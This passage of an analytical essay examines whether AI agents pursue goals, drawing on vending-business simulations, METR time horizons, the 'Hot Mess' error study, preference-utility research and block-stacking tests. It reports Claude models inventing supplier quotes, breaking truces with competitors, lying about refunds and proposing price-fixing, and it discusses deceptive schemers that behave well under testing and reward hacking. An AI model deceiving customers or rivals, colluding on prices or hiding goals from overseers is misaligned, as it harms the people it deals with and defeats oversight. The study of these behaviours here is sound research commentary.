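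The trend since then has been uneven. Opus 4.8 misbehaved less than its predecessors, with only some price-fixing left, and it also earned less. The bad behaviour returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Opus 5 went further, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It broke 11 truces with its competitors and paid customers just $8.54 in the Arena. It noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and later proposed minimum prices anyway.

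This is steering in the sense defined at the start. The system changed its methods to suit the circumstances, from haggling to false quotes to control of a rival's supplies, while the outcome stayed the same. It is hard to see how a system with no goal in any sense could do that for a simulated year.

The goal was an instructed one, though. Andon Labs' prompt told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, so a model that lied about a refund was pursuing the goal it had been given, by means it chose itself. Winning didn't require dishonesty, either. In the Arena round that TechFeed describes, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, while TechRepublic reports that "GPT" broke only two truces and Opus 5 broke 11. The models seem to differ in their propensity for dishonesty. People who would never cheat a customer will bluff at poker, so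 some of that difference may depend on whether a model takes the exercise for a game.

The early collapses are now weak evidence that language models in general lack goals, because models of the same broad kind stick to the same aim on a harder version of the task. A later model's behavior can't refute the narrower claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no goals, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's other runs are better evidence. With the same weights and instructions, it ran the business competently in some of them. If it had no goal when it wrote to the FBI, then either it had none in the good runs, which leaves the weekend sales figures unexplained, or it lost its goal along the way. The second is plausible, but it would mean that the model had a goal to begin with.

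### Why long tasks fail when each step is reliable

One reason long tasks are hard is that the chance of a mistake grows with every step, whether or not the system has goals. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it succeeds only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

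Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to ask how long a task a system can complete at a given success rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H it can string together with an overall success rate s is

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 69-step task about half the time. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it can manage 693 steps at the same success rate. On a test of single steps, the second system looks barely better than the first, but it can do tasks ten times as long. A sudden improvement on long tasks may therefore mean only that a system is making fewer mistakes, not that it has acquired a new kind of persistence.

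The formula assumes that mistakes can't be repaired, but pursuing a goal often involves repairing them. A person who takes a wrong turn usually notices and finds another way. A system that can do this can complete long tasks even if its individual steps are quite unreliable, so we would like to know whether agents fail as often as the formula predicts.

### A half-life for AI agents

The data for this question come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often AI agents completed them. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

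Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a very simple model fits these data. In this model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would take. Because this chance, called the *hazard rate*, is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

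The model predicts how much the horizon shrinks when we require a higher success rate. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³, or roughly 50 per cent, chance of completing all three, so its 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The exact ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If he was right, the likely reason is that tasks consist of many sub-tasks that must all succeed, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

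Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits much less well. METR first measured its 50 per cent horizon at 289 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but it was 27. Opus 4.5 could do some very long tasks but failed surprisingly often on short ones.

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the hazard rise or fall during a task. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If so, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, and the effect is stronger for people. But a k of 0.6 still gives Opus 4.5 an 80 per cent horizon of only about 44 minutes, and Ord admits he is "pretty puzzled" by the model.

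A falling hazard would be evidence about goals, because a system that learns its way around a task and repairs its errors should become less likely to fail as it goes on. But the curve can't show that the hazard falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy ones.

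Opus 4.5's two figures show how simply this can happen. If the agent has a half-life of 29 minutes on 40 per cent of tasks and about 18 hours on the rest, it succeeds on 52 per cent of 27-minute tasks of the first kind and 98 per cent of the second, or 80 per cent overall. On 289-minute tasks, it fails nearly all of the first kind and succeeds on 83 per cent of the second, so its overall success rate is 50 per cent. These half-lives are made up to fit, but they reproduce both horizons without the hazard changing during any task.

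Zhao shows that running the same agent on the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. If the differences lie between tasks, repeated runs should tend to succeed or fail together. In METR's original data, the results for five leading models suggest that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The whole inference also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Experiments that vary the length of the same task would be needed to settle the question.

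### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge from training, and nearly every model got the first step right. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

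The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one they had written, and varied how many of its answers were wrong. Even with a perfect record, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The models also made more new errors when the record contained more errors, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. In the largest models they tried, length alone had almost no effect, but errors in the record still reduced accuracy.

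They suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. This fits what happened to Gemma, which became much calmer when researchers hid its earlier replies. It would also help to explain why a misread delivery was so hard to recover from. After 50 messages about a collapsing business, the likeliest next message is another one. (In Vending-Bench this is a conjecture, since nobody edited the records there.)

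Models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect. When Qwen3 models used their reasoning mode, accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the record was correct or entirely wrong. The researchers give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. Or the models may ignore the record, as their reasoning made no reference to earlier answers. The first would be a change in what the model steers towards, while the second would only keep earlier errors from influencing it. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason, so ignoring the record may be enough to explain the result.

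Self-conditioning is therefore poor evidence that a system has no goal. The model has both an instruction and a bad example, and it follows the example too often. We could call that a weak goal or a strong habit, and the experiment doesn't show which. It does show that the failure depends on what is in the record, which somebody can edit without changing the model.

### How far horizons have grown

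METR's 2025 paper found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every 207 days. Its researchers also read a sample of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes, whereas older ones had repeated the action that failed. This adaptation is closer to evidence of steering than any horizon is, although the finding comes from a few dozen transcripts.

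Growth has since sped up. In METR's January 2026 update, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Opus 4.5 had scored 289 minutes on the older set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

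METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, because its present tasks are too short to show where models that capable start to fail. The estimates also depend on how evaluators count attempts in which a model cheats. Horizons are much shorter when higher reliability is required, so a system that can do two days' work half the time may still fail at a task that takes half an hour. In its 2025 paper, METR put the 80 per cent horizon at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50 per cent horizon, and said it had too little data to estimate a 95 per cent horizon with confidence.

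### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion to the sceptics from early failures on long tasks. In a 2023 essay, he accepted that the AI systems of the time showed little sign of wanting anything and were bad at long tasks, and argued that these were more or less the same fact. During a long project in the real world, suppliers fail to deliver, tools break and assumptions turn out to be false. To finish anyway, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way round it and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting in a behaviourist sense, which describes what the system does and implies nothing about feelings. He expects systems to show more of it as they get better at long tasks, whether or not anyone sets out to build it in.

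The vending results fit Soares's argument well. The models that gave up at the first missing delivery made little money, and the ones that now make the most find ways round the obstacles that suppliers, customers and competitors create. Soares's sense of wanting is very close to what "goal" means here, so his argument supports the view that current agents have goals, at least while they are working.

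But a long task doesn't necessarily have many obstacles. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, which would allow only about one error in 9,750 additions. That required reliability, and a pocket calculator is more reliable still. Greater reliability probably also explains some of the growth in time horizons, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes has less to recover from. Soares's argument applies to the growth that comes from recovering, but a time horizon doesn't separate that from the growth that comes from reliability.

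The persistence may also come partly from outside the model. Claudius did better once Anthropic made it follow a checklist and showed it what each item had cost, and an automatic message kept directing the simulated shopkeepers back to their mission. Soares could fairly reply that the combined system still steers towards profit, and that a customer who never gets a refund won't care which part is responsible. But the source matters to whether the model has a goal of its own, because a target held in a prompt or checklist disappears when somebody deletes it. Soares worries about systems that keep returning to a target their makers didn't choose. The shops provide no evidence about that, because in every one somebody had asked the model to make a profit.

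## The same question asked many times: random and consistent errors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran its simulated vending business well in some runs and badly in others, with the same weights and instructions. If it had been pursuing something other than profit, we would expect it to go wrong in much the same way every time. This suggests that researchers can study a model's goals by giving it the same task many times and checking whether its errors repeat, without looking inside the model or asking it about its goals.

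Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research programme run by Anthropic. They ask whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended, or by taking nonsensical actions that don't further any goal. They call a system that fails in the second way a hot mess.

### Splitting an error in two

The method uses a standard formula from statistics:

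error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is then

error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 when a model makes exactly the same mistake in every sample, and it approaches 1 when nearly all of the error comes from variation between samples.

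For a question with four options, we can write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a wrong pick as, for example, (0, 1, 0, 0). Adding up the squared differences gives a wrong pick an error of 2 and a right one an error of 0. Suppose a model picks the right option 40 per cent of the time and each wrong option 20 per cent of the time. Its average error is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. The other 0.72 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.72/1.2, or 0.6.

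| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks a wrong option, at random | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Picks any option at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise random | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

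These scores don't correspond neatly to whether a model has a goal. A model that picks at random scores 0.5. The model that is right 40 per cent of the time scores higher, although its answers lean towards the right one. For the model that always picks a wrong option at random, two-thirds of the error counts as bias because it never picks the right option. Guessing would find the right option a quarter of the time, so this model must either have a misconception that rules it out or be avoiding it.

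Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to detect confabulation. To compute their measure, *semantic entropy*, they collect several answers to one question and group those that mean the same thing, so "3 July" and "the third of July" count as the same answer. The entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays form three equal groups, so their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1. Three answers with the same date would give 0. Unlike error-incoherence, semantic entropy can be computed without knowing the right answer, so it can flag a doubtful reply to a real user. But it will miss a false answer that the model gives every time.

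### Thirty attempts at each question

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the models are now several generations old. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (many academic and professional subjects). They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real software problems, and a set of safety questions, such as how the model would react to being disconnected.

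The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each, so "variance" on those benchmarks includes sensitivity to the examples as well as randomness in sampling. In the main results, the leading models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one, and the researchers used a version of the formula for probabilities. They report that the squared-error version showed the same patterns.

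On SWE-bench, they applied the formula to the automatic tests that check each repair. Suppose an agent passes a test with probability q. Its error on that test is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is q. Over many tests, if we pick one of the agent's failures at random and run the agent again, error-incoherence is the chance that it will now pass that test. A high value means that many of the failures involve things the agent can do but doesn't do reliably. This is useful information about reliability, but an agent with a definite goal could have any value.

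The safety questions are more relevant to goals. The researchers published one about being disconnected, and Sonnet 4 switched between its two options with almost every new sample. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. Still, someone who asked it only once could have reported that Sonnet 4 wanted to keep running or that it didn't, and we would have learned little from either report.

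### Why errors scatter more when models reason for longer

In every task and model, the share of error due to variance rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. They also removed the answer options from the safety questions, let the models answer freely, and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With few exceptions, these lists also varied more when the models had reasoned for longer.

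Hard questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain the result. To check this, the researchers split a model's attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. On GPQA, the longer attempts differed only slightly in accuracy, but their errors were much less consistent. The researchers found a similar difference on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

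Larger reasoning budgets, which users can set on some models, had a different effect. On GPQA, they improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So reasoning by itself doesn't seem to make errors random. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to go back and correct mistakes. When a model reasons for unusually long without being told to, the length may be a result of confusion rather than its cause.

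They also took 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias didn't change. For the model in the table that is right 40 per cent of the time, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02, and error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.04. Averaging doesn't change the model or any goals it has, so a fall in error-incoherence doesn't mean that a system has become more goal-directed. Averaging is also of little use once an agent has acted, for example by deleting a file or sending an email.

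### Whether larger models fail more randomly

The effect of model size was much less clear. The researchers measured the difficulty of each MMLU question by how long one of the larger Qwen3 models reasoned about it. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but somewhat more random on the hardest. Larger models made fewer errors in both cases, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

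The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, calls this selective. In Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The critic thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. One of the researchers replied that the conclusion depends on how we weigh the experiments, since two of the three kinds of evidence show incoherence clearly rising with size. But those two are an experiment with toy networks and a survey of opinions. The tests on actual language models gave mixed results, and the team's summary now describes the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

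For the toy experiment, the researchers wrote a program that moves downhill in small steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. They trained networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the program's next step. Then they let each network make its own way down from 4,096 different starting points. Everyone knows where the lowest point is, so it is easy to divide the networks' misses into bias and variance. (The networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance here is between starting points and not between repeated samples.)

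Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. If they are right, this counts against treating random failure as evidence that a system has no goal. Variance made up the largest share of error in the largest networks, which were also the best at reaching the same point from wherever they started.

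In the 2023 survey, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later worked on the paper, asked colleagues to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five colleagues ranked them by intelligence and another six by coherence, which he described as how well a single set of goals explains what something does. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and noted that his colleagues disagreed widely about coherence. He also acknowledged that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand less of their behaviour.

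That is a serious problem for the survey, because a person with many aims, some of them obscure to us, will look less coherent than a thermostat despite having more goals. The critique adds that coherence in this sense seems unrelated to how much harm something can do.

### Optimisers are rare, but so is grammatical English

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect random failure. A language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that its state changes step by step according to a rule. An *optimiser* is a system whose steps all serve to bring some quantity closer to its best value. Most dynamical systems aren't optimisers, and making one behave like an optimiser requires many constraints. Hägele and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect AI systems to act as coherent optimisers unless someone puts considerable effort into making them do so.

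*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers with a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 argues that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare among all possible dynamical systems, yet language models do both because developers trained them to. The critic adds that AI companies are now working hard to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods.

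A member of the team accepted the comparison with English and said that it was the point, because developers have to work for every useful property. The same researcher replied that the companies' efforts are meant to reduce the number of errors, not to change the proportion that is random. This seems right, and it explains how models can become much better at long tasks while their remaining errors stay inconsistent. But it also means that we can learn very little about any particular model from the theoretical argument. The fact that few of all possible systems steer doesn't show whether training has produced one that does.

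### What "incoherent" leaves out

Much of the dispute is about the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent person is confused and ineffective. In the paper's sense, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent, although it would hardly ever fail. One objection in the critique is that it is unclear why anyone should be reassured that such a model's errors are mostly random. Another is that a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as perfectly coherent.

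The researchers accepted much of this. One of them commented under the critique that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and mentioned two other kinds of coherence they hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The vending businesses show that errors can be related within a transcript without being consistent between samples. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly decided that its business had closed, most of its later errors followed from that, but they would count mostly as variance because other runs went well.

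The team then revised its text to use the term "error incoherence" and to state that the measure concerns the make-up of errors, not how often they occur. In the original blog post, the team called the results "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. It now calls them "a piece of evidence". It also replaced the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with a narrower claim about errors, and dropped a point about the dangers of unpredictable AI. Finally, it added a point about the limits of its method, which needs a well-defined right answer and is therefore of limited use for studying open-ended or hidden goals.

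The researchers still defended the main idea. In their view, a model whose rare errors are mostly random is in a much better position than one whose errors are consistent. If the first kind of model pursued a goal that training hadn't given it, they argue, that goal would at least differ from one copy to the next or change over time.

That claim about danger may well be correct, but it leaves open whether the model has goals. Imagine a model that adopts a different aim in each conversation and pursues it competently until the conversation ends, which is roughly how Goldstein and Levinstein suggest thinking of a model's sessions. Its errors would vary a great deal between samples, so its error-incoherence would be very high. The measure can't distinguish this model from one that has no aim.

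It also cannot distinguish either of them from a model that tries to follow its instructions and sometimes slips. The researchers illustrate a hot mess with an AI that "intends to run the nuclear power plant, but gets distracted reading French poetry". This AI is bad at keeping to its instructed goal, but it does have one, because it could not be distracted from running the plant unless it had set out to run it.

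Randomness can even serve a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a good opponent is to choose each move at random, so a player who wants to win will play differently from game to game. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoid mistaking this kind of randomness for error because they measure outcomes, such as whether a repair passes its tests, rather than the steps that led to them. A system that takes a different route every time still has no variance on their measure if it always reaches the same result, as a system with a goal should. They could make the mistake only when the outcome they measure is itself one choice within a larger task, where choosing at random might help.

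### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

We can't conclude from random errors that a system lacks a goal, or from consistent errors that it has a bad one. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment because a system with the wrong goal should keep producing the same wrong outcome. But inability can have the same effect. No seahorse emoji exists, so models failed every time they tried to print one, but they weren't aiming for a horse or a dragon. The critique includes the same objection to the toy experiment. The smallest networks consistently missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming for a different point.

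The researcher who replied found the distinction confusing, since an inability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. The reply also argued that measured trends should be a better guide to future AI than thought experiments, because trends in small systems have often predicted how large ones behave. That is a good reason to measure trends, but a trend in bias still combines the effects of inability and tendency, and we would need to know how much comes from each before we could say anything about aims.

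The finding about reasoning length has a similar weakness. If a short argument can make only option A look right, while longer arguments can make a plausible case for A, B or C, then attempts with longer reasoning will end in more varied answers, whoever is doing the reasoning. The variety would be due to the question rather than the model. The researchers compared attempts at the same question to rule out difficulty, and the similar accuracy of the long and short halves helps with that. But it doesn't rule out this explanation, because long and short attempts could be equally accurate and still differ in how many options they can reach.

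To test this, people or a different model could read the short and long arguments with the final answers removed, and mark which options each argument could support. If the long arguments supported no more options than the short ones, the scatter would be more likely to come from the model.

Mistakes are often not random. A trick question can lead nearly everyone to the same wrong answer, and Simhi and colleagues found that models' confident errors recurred in different settings far more often than chance would predict. Errors on long tasks could therefore have become more uniform, so it was worth finding out that they didn't. Some readers thought the finding was trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and they assumed that mistakes are random.

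### Where a wrong goal would show up

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was insignificant in their tasks, since a test of science knowledge or a software repair leaves little room for rewarding the wrong thing. They expect that where developers do reward the wrong thing, the second gap will dominate as models improve and other errors shrink.

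For this reason, they think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking. That follows from their framework, but it also limits their main result, because they found mostly random failures on tasks where they had little reason to expect a consistent wrong aim. It would be more surprising if failures stayed random on tasks where cheating earned more reward than doing the work.

Another objection in the critique is that the paper practically assumes away *deceptive schemers*, systems that hide a goal from their developers and act on it when they can. A member of the team replied that a schemer fits the framework easily, because it would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome and so would show up as bias.

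This is true of a schemer that acts on its goal while researchers are watching. But a schemer that behaves well in tests would make only the ordinary mistakes of an honest model, and would look just as random. The measure also makes rare but perfectly consistent misbehavior look almost like noise. The last model in the table is right nine times out of ten and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. If that option stood for an act of sabotage, the model's error-incoherence would still be 0.9, because the measure compares each answer with the average of all the answers, including the right ones. Looking at the errors alone would reveal the pattern immediately, because they are all identical.

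### Do models have stable preferences?

People also disagree about whether the preferences models state are noise or follow a pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

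If a model's choices are coherent, it should be possible to place all the outcomes on a single scale of value, called a *utility function*. Because the choices vary from sample to sample, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the distance between the two outcomes into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

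This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also made fewer circular choices, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Tossing a coin would produce such a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. This is hard to explain if a model has no ordering of any kind and answers at random.

Two further results are closer to evidence of goals. The researchers described simple situations in which one state was likely to lead to a good outcome and another to a bad one. Larger models valued the states mostly by their likely outcomes, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more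 than 60 per cent of the time. But the models could name a painting without giving anything up, and none had to find another way to save it when the first was blocked.

In the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They described such results as deeply ingrained biases and noted that the model may deny having them if asked directly.

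Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this by giving GPT-4o a neutral option. When the model had to favour one country or the other on a four-point scale, it again ranked some countries above others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option in the middle, it chose that for every pair of countries. The contrast is striking, though this isn't an exact replication, because they averaged the ratings instead of fitting utility curves.

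They found similar instability when they gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models judged pairs of job application letters written to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models to explain themselves before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of the six values.

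The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues average over many samples and both orders of the options, so they measure the preferences that remain after random variation averages out. Khan and colleagues change the format and measure how much the answers change. A model can have a very orderly set of preferences in one format and a different set in another, just as it can make consistent errors with one prompt and different errors with the next. Philosophers who ascribe goals in order to predict behaviour need the preferences to stay the same across such changes.

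The result about lives also has two readings. GPT-4o may be indifferent between nationalities and break ties consistently when forced to choose, like a person who always puts on the left shoe first without valuing the left foot more. Or training may have taught it that "No preference" is the proper answer, so that only a forced choice reveals its leanings. Khan and colleagues favour something closer to the first reading, but their experiment is consistent with both.

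Unequal numbers would help to separate the two. Even with "No preference" available, a model that really valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones should choose to save one Japanese person over five Americans, while a model that was only breaking ties should save the five. If the model picked "No preference" again, that answer would imply that five lives are worth no more than one, which would suggest that it is a reflex rather than a judgement about value.

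Sofroniew and colleagues could change which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred by adding emotion vectors, so choices of this kind depend partly on something inside the model and aren't only a product of how the question is worded. To find out whether they amount to a goal, researchers would have to test whether the model still favours the same activities when it can actually do them, and when the preferred one takes more work to reach.

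## Stacking blocks: telling inability from lack of effort

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It wasn't told the heights, but it could measure any block any number of times, and it had been told that the readings were noisy. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built the towers without taking more. The towers weren't the best possible.

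To show that a model did badly from lack of effort rather than inability, researchers need to know what it can do, separately from what it did. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, measures this by testing each part of a task separately. The researchers calculate how well a model would do on the whole task if it fully used the skills it showed on the parts, then compare that with how well it actually does. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so a model can do a task badly and still score highly if it does as well as its skills allow.

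### Four building tasks and a formula

Each task used three, four or five simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Work out, from known heights, how to divide the blocks into two nearly equal towers | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
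| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build | All of these |

The third task made building harder by giving each action a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one. Each status report had the same chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

The score is

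goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the model used its skills fully, and 0 means that it did no better than random choices. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its skills.

A simulation estimates how tall the two-block tower would be if the model fully used its skills. It adds errors to the blocks' true heights, similar to the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate a height. It then picks the two blocks that seem tallest with these errors included and records their true combined height.

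Here is an example with invented numbers, in centimetres:

| | Random pair | Full use of skills | Actual tower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 17 | 16.5 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 15 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Model A builds the taller tower but gets the lower score, because it measures well enough to have built an even taller one. Model B scores 1 because it does as well as its test results predict. It would get that score whether it is bad at measuring or just takes one careless reading whatever the task, since a model that is equally lazy on the parts and the whole looks unskilled. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that a small task requires less motivation than a large one.

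### Fewer measurements in a larger task

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They also tried reasoning models, but those often invented the simulation's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall might be noise. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task.

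Taking fewer readings can be sensible, though. In another attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once, saw that two stood out as the tallest, and measured only those two again, three times each. It built the tallest possible tower, and more readings of the short blocks would have wasted time. Everitt and colleagues accept that fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most didn't.

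The longer conversation might also have made the models worse at measuring. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the measurements one block at a time in a single conversation, and only then asked for towers. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task alone, so length isn't the full explanation. But with this guidance, the models didn't have to organise the steps themselves, and poor organisation is a capability failure. The researchers reply that the transcripts nearly always show the right general approach, although some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

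The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. These results suggest the score reflects something fairly stable about a model rather than an accident of one task.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller two-block towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The effect was clearest with five blocks. The researchers say that even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its skills allowed. This is odd, because they also rank it as one of the two most goal-directed models.

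An online comment, *GDM paper*, puts both of those models above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70, and argues that the test is already so easy that it can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts whose results predict the whole. Running a vending business for a year is not such a task.

### Able to do it, and doing something else

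*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, proposes a simpler test. A model is misaligned on a task if it doesn't give the user what they want, even though it can produce it and can tell when they want it. A model that can't produce it is incompetent rather than misaligned.

To test this, the researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, many of them preceded by three solved examples. Sometimes the examples were correct, and sometimes they contained subtle bugs, such as counting one step too far. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

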